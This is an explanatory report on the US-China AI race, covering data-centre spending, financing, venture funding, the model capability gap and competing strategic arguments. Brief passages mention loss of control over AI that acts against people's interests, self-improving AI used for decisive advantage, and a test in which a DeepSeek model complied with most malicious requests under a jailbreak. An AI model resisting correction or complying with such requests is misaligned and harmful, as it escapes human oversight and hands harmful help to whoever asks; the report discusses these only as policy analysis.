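# The US-China AI race: fear of falling behind, investment, and military-civil strategy

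## What the two countries spend on AI and how each pays for it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and many American officials and executives describe them as being in a race. Some mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Others mean a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Since September 2026, the US administration has also used "superintelligence" for AI of every kind. A common American fear is that China will get there first and gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals in a lasting way. Another fear, which applies whoever is ahead, is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

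The US government relies on export controls, which limit technology sales abroad, here mainly of advanced chips and the machines that make them. China pursues military-civil fusion, a policy of making civilian technology, firms and capital serve the armed forces, and vice versa. It also runs the AI+ initiative, a national programme to apply AI across industry, science and public services. In economics, a contest is a competition in which each side spends to raise its chance of winning a prize and gets nothing back if it loses. In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind.

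### Capital expenditure in 2026

The largest sums spent on AI are capital expenditure (capex), which is money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres, chips and power supply. Most of it comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at just over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies forecast $720 to $740 billion for the full year: about $220 billion from Amazon, $195 to $205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135 to $145 billion from Meta. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives matching full-year figures for Amazon and Microsoft.

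In January, the same four companies had forecast spending about $640 billion, so their plans grew by roughly $80 billion or more within the year. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Early guidance for 2027 is higher still, and Fitzgerald thinks spending of $1 trillion is likely.

The fullest estimate of China's spending is in *Examining China’s AI Financing*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published in September 2026. Rhodium expects China's capital spending on AI infrastructure to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about double the 2025 level, and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It estimates that Chinese companies spend 15 to 20% as much as American companies on this infrastructure.

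### Why the totals are hard to compare

Fitzgerald's American total includes everything the four companies invest, some of which has little to do with AI, while Rhodium's Chinese total counts only AI infrastructure. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business.

The lists of firms differ too. Rhodium surveyed 13 companies: the hyperscalers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the equipment maker Huawei, three state-owned telecom carriers, the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax, and four data centre operators. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, is not on the list, yet Rhodium names its enlarged plan as the biggest contributor to this year's growth, so it is unclear how much of ByteDance's spending the total includes. This matters a good deal because *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel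 and Schaabi, 2026) describes ByteDance as the largest spender. By the count of SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the paper, ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's completed data centre capacity and rents nearly all of that space. The landlords pay for the buildings, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange and publish little.

Goldman Sachs, in an analysis quoted in Chinese by Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, uses yet another set of companies. It compares five American firms with four Chinese ones, including ByteDance, and finds a wider gap than Rhodium does.

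| Estimate for 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | $720–740 billion: all capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | none given |
| Rhodium Group | about $800 billion: data centre investment | $139 billion: AI infrastructure, from a survey of 13 firms |
| Goldman Sachs, in Wallstreetcn | over $750 billion: capex of the same four and Oracle | about $100 billion: capex of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu |

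Goldman's analysts warn against reading their figures as a measure of computing power, because building a data centre costs far less in China and the state leads a large part of the investment. The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, sets aside 2 trillion yuan for a national computing network that includes data centres, or roughly $60 billion a year at Rhodium's exchange rate. Adding all of it to Rhodium's total could well count some spending twice, because the state carriers are among the 13 firms in that total and may build part of the network. China's grid companies plan to invest a further 5 trillion yuan over the same years, according to Everlyn and colleagues. AI data centres will draw on that grid, but none of the totals in the table includes this investment.

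Google reports that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. If that split is typical, China's lower costs for land, labour and buildings affect only about a third of the bill, which limits how far they can close the gap with the United States. Most of the rest goes on chips. Rhodium finds that chip shortages, caused partly by export controls, have held down Chinese spending.

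The two countries can also be compared by physical capacity, which the industry measures in electrical power. Everlyn and colleagues put American data centre capacity at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at over 24, or about 43% of the American figure. The Chinese figure excludes about 20 gigawatts of projects with completion dates and another 30 that companies have only announced. Goldman's estimate is higher, at 60% of American capacity in mid-2025. Published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15, so neither figure should be treated as precise. Counts of the buildings also differ. Stanford's AI Index lists about 449 Chinese data centres for 2025, while SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000.

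Some data-centre capacity is also unsuitable for AI. Many Chinese data centres predate the AI boom and were built for small customers, and vacancy is high even though firms are short of space suited to AI. But Chinese hyperscalers also lease data centres abroad and rent hundreds of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run) from Western cloud companies, so some capex counted as American pays for machines that Chinese firms use.

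The ratio of at least five to one in annual spending probably overstates the American lead in buildings and power, which is closer to two to one. The lead in the newest chips is probably wider than two to one, because most of the extra money goes to them.

### How American companies raise the money

Until recently the American hyperscalers could pay for data centres out of their own earnings. Over the past decade, capital spending took about 40% of the cash from their operations. This year it takes nearly all of it, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate cited in Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), a Chinese article about Rhodium Group's report. Rhodium found that the combined free cash flow (the cash left from operations after capital spending) of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026.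 By the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

The same five companies have covered the shortfall by borrowing. They raised a net $163 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly through long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Lenders have become choosier. In February investors ordered almost five dollars of bonds for each dollar on offer, but by July they ordered less than two, according to figures from the asset manager Apollo reported by Huxiu. When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July, it had to pay about a fifth of a percentage point more on the longest ones to find buyers.

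Some large obligations are mostly missing from this year's capex because they are counted later or not at all. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and a further $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Meta owns a fifth of a set of data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029.

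OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the best-known American models, have no large older business to draw on, so they raise money by selling shares, so far mainly to private investors. KPMG (2026) records funding rounds of $122 billion by OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026 and $65 billion by Anthropic in the second. In September, Rhodium expected Anthropic to sell shares to the public as well, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a listing this year.

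### How Chinese companies raise the money

Chinese hyperscalers face the same squeeze on a smaller scale. The free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Their internal funds come largely from online shopping, advertising and entertainment, so weak household spending in China leaves them less money for AI.

China's big technology companies borrow from banks and have issued few bonds, even though credit is cheaper in China. Tencent and Baidu pay about 2.6% on long-term yuan bonds, whereas the big American cloud companies pay an average of about 4.4% on theirs. According to Huxiu's summary, Rhodium attributes the preference for banks partly to their requiring less disclosure than the bond market and readily accepting data centres as collateral. ByteDance borrows mostly offshore, and in September it reportedly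 raised $29.6 billion from about 30 banks. For smaller operators, leasing companies finance much of the equipment. Leasing was used in 54% of new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026, and 15 leasing firms took losses when one heavily indebted operator in Sichuan went bankrupt.

Independent Chinese developers have few assets to borrow against, so they depend on selling shares. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, well ahead of their American counterparts. Together with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, they raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, the four raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion), including stock market sales. Raising that much depends on investor sentiment in the stock market, which has worsened. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shanghai's technology index has fallen 43% since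 late July. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects finance to limit Chinese AI more than chips will in the long run.

The Chinese state is the obvious source of money to cover a shortfall, and it has a lot to spend. It invests mainly through government guidance funds, which put public capital alongside private money in industries that officials favour. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* counts 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments to these funds over two decades. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* gives a total of $912 billion over one decade for government venture funds. Both totals cover many industries besides AI, including electric vehicles and telecoms, and neither is comparable to the American capex figures.

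Much of China's government support for AI is local. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, 80% of the competition for government support takes place at the local level. Shenzhen, for instance, has its own 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Local support spreads money widely, including to poorer regions that private investors avoid. But CSIS says that subsidizing whole sectors draws in many competitors and drives down profits. It also reports that about a third of industries receive support for only a year, and that investors charge more for their capital because they cannot tell how long the support will last.

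Chinese officials have so far preferred hardware. Since 2023, guidance funds and other state investment platforms have supplied 47% of the equity invested in AI chips and servers, and mostly state-owned banks have supplied another 14%, while private investors have provided most of the money for models and applications. Rhodium expects this pattern to last, though there are small signs of change. In May, Caixin Global (2026) reported that the national chip fund had been invited to join DeepSeek's financing round. State banks have also begun to lend against a firm's computing power and its volume of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, though Caixin Global (2026) put the typical loan at only several million yuan.

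The two countries' funding systems overlap. CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies on American stock exchanges, including Alibaba and Baidu, so American savers own a share of China's AI build-out.

### Venture funding of AI startups

The two countries differ most in venture capital, the money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. The data firm PitchBook covers both countries. Tng and George (2026) use its records in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* and count $10.5 billion of venture investment in Chinese AI companies in 2025, less than half the 2021 peak of $23.3 billion. In the United States, venture investment in all sectors totaled $320 billion in 2025, and 65.4% of it went to AI, according to the industry association NVCA (2026). That is about $209 billion, or twenty times the Chinese total. Stan cites a different dataset, in which private AI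 investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23.

Both figures have risen steeply in 2026. American venture investment reached $515.8 billion by the end of September, and NVCA puts the AI share at 82.7%, or about $427 billion. Much of the money went to a few companies, with five taking $195.6 billion in the first quarter, according to PitchBook (2026). In China, AI startups raised $9.1 billion by 12 April, almost as much as in the whole of 2025. The second quarter was far larger. KPMG lists rounds of $7.4 billion for DeepSeek, $2.5 billion for StepFun and $2 billion for Moonshot between April and June, which together exceed PitchBook's 2025 total for Chinese AI startups. Across all industries, American venture investment that quarter was about four times the Chinese figure.

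The twenty-to-one ratio is already out of date, though no one has yet published a full-year figure to replace it. It also never captured everything Chinese developers could raise, because venture capital excludes money from a stock market listing. Adding venture funding to capex would count some dollars twice, because AI developers spend much of what they raise on renting computers from the hyperscalers.

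### How close the best models are

Chinese models are not far behind frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time, even though spending alone would suggest a large gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the delay in days for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each one, he finds the first day when a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that allows comparison over time.

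On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by then the leading model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The delay grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, but customers had been able to use the model over the internet since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Raschka dates closed models from the day the public can use them, and dating Kimi the same way gives a delay of about 52 days.

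Estimates of the gap vary with the measure used. On a second index from the same testing company, Kimi scored above Claude Fable 5.1 at its launch and below only Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical gap at six to 18 months. An earlier analysis with almost the same title as Raschka's, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests probably understate the gap.

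Raschka's three-month estimate also leaves out models that companies keep private. He notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger. The estimate also omits closed Chinese models, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The scores measure what one copy of a model can do. The number of copies a country can run at once for its businesses, laboratories or armed forces depends on chips and data centres, where the American lead is much larger than three months of model development would suggest.

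## The case that the United States must outspend China and win

The United States spends at least five times as much on AI infrastructure as China, but its best public models are only about three months ahead of China's best open model. People who think the United States must win see this narrow lead as a reason to spend more.

This view had official backing well before the current boom. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence bill, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. In its final report, quoted in The Washington Times (2021), the commission judged China an "AI peer in many areas" and wrote that America must win the competition. In NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, the commissioners wrote that small increases in federal research budgets would not be enough and warned, "This will be expensive". But they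 thought America could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology with China, Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

In 2024 the argument shifted to AGI. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail," he argued that superintelligence would give whoever led in developing it a decisive military advantage. According to Lawfare, he was also raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis.

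Four months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with any country that supported its strategy. Eventually, he argued, even its rivals would do better by joining than by competing. Amodei called this his "current guess" at the best approach.

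The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most ambitious proposal in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of all others. All 12 members voted for the report, though it did not say how much to spend on the programme. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that America should expect Chinese progress to surprise it at any time.

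The most recent major statement is *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He thinks even a two-month advantage is extremely valuable, because customers want the best model available and competitors copy new ideas within months.

### How a lead could compound

The boldest claim in these texts is that a lead will grow once AI systems do AI research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how a company with more computing power can run more experiments and so find more ways to get a better model out of the same chips. The better model then does more of the research and helps build its successor. Zuckerberg imagines a system that improves its own efficiency until it gets 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. Its owner could then use a fraction of the world's computers to outmatch everyone else combined. He concludes that any laboratory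 that refuses to let AI work on improving itself will fall behind.

Aschenbrenner also expects automated researchers to do decades of military research in a few years, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap means in war. The American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. By his figures, it won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could launch them. If AI improves itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

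How much a three-month lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that capability, on some scale, doubles every year, and that a rival follows the same path three months behind. The leader is always about 19% ahead. If capability starts to double every month, the same three months make the leader eight times as capable as its rival. The lead would grow beyond three months only if the leader also improved faster than its rival, for instance because it had more computing power.

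Copying could erode an American lead. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China could easily steal key algorithms from American laboratories, or even a finished model that does AI research. China might then overtake those laboratories if it were less concerned about safety. Anthropic says that Chinese companies keep up partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, and that they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it.

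So far, the public record does not show the lead compounding. Epoch AI's estimate of this year's gap is shorter than Interconnects' historical range, even though frontier models already help with AI research. But the two groups measure the gap differently, and a growing lead might appear first in unreleased models.

### Time for safety work

Some people in this camp also worry about losing control of AI, and they want a lead because it would give developers more time. Aschenbrenner expects a period in which developers cannot yet tell whether they can trust systems smarter than themselves. They might need to pause for six months, or move much of their computing power to alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. He thinks the United States could do this with a two-year lead, but would keep racing for fear of China if it were only two months ahead.

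He does not expect a treaty to help at that stage, because a government that broke it in secret could gain a decisive advantage within months. He proposes that the democracies get so far ahead that China knows it cannot win, and only then offer it a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous uses of AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

Amodei also told ChinaTalk that he was still concerned about racing, but that this did not conflict with his support for export controls because his worry was about two equally matched rivals. His company, Anthropic, argues that American laboratories take more care. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking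 method was used, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that it matters who leads, but they do not show that American companies would use a longer lead to slow down.

Other members of the camp seem reluctant to use it that way. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged risks but mainly said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead, although he accepts that more time may be justified if the lead grows beyond a few months.

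The present US lead is also too short for Aschenbrenner's plan, which includes a six-month pause. In December, Raschka measured a lead of about three months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be long enough. Critics such as the physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reject the whole strategy.

### Computing power as the American strength

Anthropic expects a lead of that length to come from computing power. It cites an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that, with stricter export controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* quotes his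 estimate that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought several American companies would have both, so what mattered was whether China could get the chips.

Aschenbrenner was less confident about chips. China could already make them at the 7-nanometre level that Nvidia had used for its A100, and he thought that would be good enough. He also thought China's higher production costs would not matter much, because manufacturing the processor itself accounts for less than 5% of what Nvidia charges for a GPU. He expected electricity to be the main constraint on the largest projects, and in a decade China had built generating capacity about equal to the US total.

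The evidence since then favours Anthropic's view on chips, because Chinese companies still cannot get enough of them. Aschenbrenner's warning about power and construction still has support, since Zuckerberg also sees slow building as an American weakness.

America also has a large advantage in private investment, although the common 23-to-one comparison exaggerates it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* points out that the Chinese total leaves out much state-directed funding.

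### Two meanings of winning

People who agree that America must win disagree about what winning means. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the US-China Commission want the United States to reach AGI or superintelligence before China does. They see the chips that China cannot buy as part of the American lead, so they want the government to withhold them. Anthropic also supports withholding chips, but it rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage.

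David Sacks, whom President Trump chose to lead White House policy on AI, and the chipmaker Nvidia measure success by how much of the world runs on American technology. They argue that the government should let American companies sell chips widely, including to China within limits, because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, write their software for Huawei's chips and find it hard to switch back. Nvidia would profit from this policy, just as Anthropic would benefit from one that holds back Chinese competitors.

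The administration has pursued parts of both. It put the words "Winning the Race" on the cover of its 2025 AI Action Plan (Phenomenal World, 2025) and promised to promote exports of American AI. That year it also let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, which angered many security experts. When it moved to allow the more powerful H200, Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

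The two groups disagree less about the rest of the world. Anthropic also wants other countries to use American chips and models, and its case against selling to China is partly about market share. If Chinese companies can fill their data centres at home with American chips, Huawei has more of its own to export. Anthropic doubts that controls have done much to speed up China's chip industry, because Beijing was investing heavily in it years before they began. Sales to China would serve Sacks's aim only if Huawei lost more business at home than it gained abroad as a result. Figures for Huawei's exports before and after the H200 decision would be little help in settling this, because Chinese factories are so short of capacity that Huawei can sell every chip it makes anyway.

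Zuckerberg takes a position between the two. He would keep the chip controls and spread American models as widely as possible, including open-source ones. He also defends distillation, arguing that anyone may learn from what they can observe. Anthropic, by contrast, wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation by Chinese laboratories is illegal.

Congress is also concerned about market share. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that the United States has no competitive alternative at their price. The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment. Congress warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars.

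The aim affects where the money should go. Reaching AGI first requires very large training runs and tight security around a few laboratories, while winning customers requires cheap models, enough data centres to serve them, and probably help from allies. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that America cannot match China's scale alone and that only a coalition can. NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* records a discussion of allied policy in which one participant listed innovation, market share and secure supply chains as the conditions for winning, and thought that democracies focus too much on innovation.

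### The argument from regret in numbers

Both groups can argue that America would regret spending too little more than spending too much, because the money wasted would matter less than losing something it may never get back. Zuckerberg comes close to this argument when he writes that falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger and longer-lasting security problem than any specific issue in AI's development. He gives no figures, but the argument is easy to quantify.

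Extra spending on the AI race is worthwhile if the cost of losing, multiplied by the reduction in the probability of losing, exceeds the amount spent. If losing would cost $10 trillion, an extra $300 billion is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of losing by more than 3 percentage points.

| Cost of losing | Fall in the chance of losing needed to justify $300 billion once | Needed to justify $300 billion a year for five years |
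|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 30 points | more than 100 points, so it cannot pay |
| $10 trillion | 3 points | 15 points |
| $100 trillion | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |

The calculation is unfair to supporters of the extra spending because it ignores the revenue that data centres earn. If the data centres earned back two thirds of the $300 billion, the net cost would be $100 billion and one point would be enough.

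The estimated cost of losing is the weakest number in the calculation. Aschenbrenner believes that the survival of the free world is at stake, and on that view even $100 trillion is too low. But if the stakes are that high, almost any measure that might help is worth its cost, including measures to slow AI down, so the calculation gives no particular reason to choose data centres. It also leaves out any added risk of losing control of AI, and including that risk would raise the break-even point.

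It is not obvious that an extra $300 billion would buy even three points. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, so the extra money would raise their spending by around 40%. At their third-quarter growth rate, they would reach that higher level about seven months later without it. The extra money would increase their total stock of machines by a smaller percentage, because the stock includes what they bought in earlier years.

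Showing that extra spending changes the chance of losing would require evidence for each step from money to outcome. First, the money must buy more computing power, which is doubtful while suppliers are running late, because higher bids may only raise prices. Then the extra computing power must lengthen the lead. The best evidence for this would come from sudden changes in China's chip supply, such as the resumption of H20 sales or the decision to allow H200 sales. If Chinese models catch up faster after large deliveries and fall back after a ban, relative computing power matters. However, smuggled chips and distillation make such comparisons hard to interpret.

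The last step in the argument, that a longer lead makes losing less likely, is the hardest to test. One case to study is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox used it to help fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025. If those fixes still protect users after Chinese developers have a comparable model, a lead of a few months will have had a lasting benefit. That would be evidence about cybersecurity, but only weak evidence about military dominance.

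The sum also assumes that China does not respond. If Beijing spends more in reply, some or all of the three points disappear while America still pays the $300 billion.

Several of the strongest supporters of winning the race put other measures ahead of spending. Aschenbrenner says that securing the laboratories against theft is the most urgent task, and Anthropic asks mainly for better enforcement of export controls and action against distillation. By June 2026 Amodei was saying that export controls and similar early policies were not enough, and that year he also called for a slowdown. Even so, these measures need to achieve much less than data centres do to justify their cost. A $10 billion security programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth of a percentage point.

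## The case that China is running a different race

Many specialists on China doubt that its government is racing to build AGI, as the case for outspending China assumes it is. They think Beijing values AI mainly for what it can do in factories, hospitals and public offices over the next few years, much as earlier governments valued electricity. Some of them add that American companies, investors and officials did the most to spread the idea of a race to AGI, and that many of these people stood to gain from it.

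### AGI in China's national plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan's goals were for China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI and to lead the world in it by 2030, according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). So China openly meant to compete, but it is less clear whether it was aiming at AGI. One research topic in the plan is the mathematics of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, which translates more literally as "general-purpose AI". Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that readers in 2017 could safely take the term in this weaker sense.

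In August 2025 China's State Council set out the AI+ initiative, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The initiative calls for AI models for scientific research, companies organised around AI from the start, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) in public services. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the text never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to lift the economy and cope with demographic problems.

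The 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, does mention AGI. It encourages work on several kinds of AI, including agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world), and calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence covers general-purpose models separately, so Qian thinks "AGI" can no longer mean just a model with many uses. Transformer puts more weight on the word "explore", which doesn't commit the government to any particular approach. Both readings can be right, because Beijing now treats AGI as worth researching but the passage sets no date or budget for it. Qian also notes that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary.

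Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, interprets the same record as steady movement towards AGI. He notes that Xi Jinping called AI a strategic lever for gaining the initiative in global technological competition in 2018, and urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in April 2025. Local governments went further. Beijing's city government helped found an AGI research institute in 2020 and promised in 2023 to explore new paths to AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year AGI plan, and Shanghai named five branches of AGI research in 2025. Johnson argues that deployment and frontier research support each other, because wide use brings revenue and political legitimacy while breakthroughs give the state control over the underlying technology.

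The local programmes are Johnson's best evidence, since they name AGI and some commit public money to it. His case is weaker on the national plans. The AI+ passages he quotes are about agents, foundation models and industry, and he infers the link to AGI. AGI's rise in Chinese policy was not steady either, because the 2025 AI+ text leaves out a term that the 2017 plan used, whatever it meant there.

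### Putting AI to use

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. China's main planning agency made a similar argument in the *People's Daily*, comparing AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If that comparison is right, the country that spreads good models most widely through its economy gains most, and a three-month lead in the best model matters much less.

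Chinese companies are competing instead on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, according to Kyle Chan, a fellow at the think tank Brookings, in *China is running multiple AI races*. Efficiency means getting more out of each chip. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, only some parts process each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion of them, or less than 4%, for each token, as Zhou reports in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026). Developers also store a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs.

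Most leading Chinese companies give their models away to win users, then charge for services around them. Their models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Chinese companies are also building AI into robotaxis, humanoid robots, and phones with assistants that operate other apps, all of which benefit from China's cheap manufacturing.

Chan thinks Chinese companies took this path partly because they lack the chips and money to match American computing power, and partly because government policy pushes them towards practical uses. Chan testified to a House committee that if the race were only about computing power and AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage. However, a company that uses its chips more efficiently can also train a more capable model on them, so Chinese progress on efficiency would also help China in a race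 to AGI.

The two governments also seem to measure leadership in AI differently. According to Turbov (2026), Washington judges it by computing scale, market value and test scores, while Beijing looks at how deeply AI has entered industry and public services. Both could therefore believe they were ahead in the same year.

Harvard political scientist Graham Allison has called the American approach a "cosmic bet" on AI. An essay on the Greek site cfir.gr contrasts this with a Chinese "portfolio approach", in which AI is one of several large technological and industrial bets. China's guidance funds fit that description, since they also back electric vehicles and telecoms. If AI earns less than investors hope, China would have other industries to fall back on. But the contrast makes the American bet sound more deliberate than it was. Chinese officials do plan across industries, whereas companies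 and their investors made most of the American bet, each for their own reasons.

### Who promoted the story of a race

The Transformer article draws on a 2026 study that its author, Lu, wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. They trace how American technology companies have invoked the race with China since 2017, in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and which policies the companies wanted. Because the study is a history built from cases, it can show who made the argument and when, but not how many decisions the argument changed.

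The *New Yorker* reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that his warning was only a sales pitch. Nine years later, Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to gather the computing power such a project would need.

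In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind its Chinese competitors. Defence contractors made a similar case for military AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. By 2026 the United States was spending at least five times as much as China on AI infrastructure.

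In 2024 opponents used the argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Responsible Statecraft, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen said that when he brings up China, policymakers who favour regulation start talking about beating the Chinese.

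The following year OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the administration's AI Action Plan. It brought China into every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", a phrase quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Anthropic and Google also wrote about competition in their submissions. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks that since the mid-2010s companies have used the idea of an arms race mainly to resist regulation.

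These companies clearly had something to gain, but that does not make their claims false. OpenAI took its 2030 date from China's own plan. The companies' interests also conflict, since Nvidia cites the race as a reason to sell chips to China and Anthropic cites it as a reason to withhold them. Self-interest may explain why so many companies talk about a race, but it explains less well which of them the government listens to. Chinese writers use the same language. Zhou, for example, describes an escalating contest between models and a narrowing gap between the two countries.

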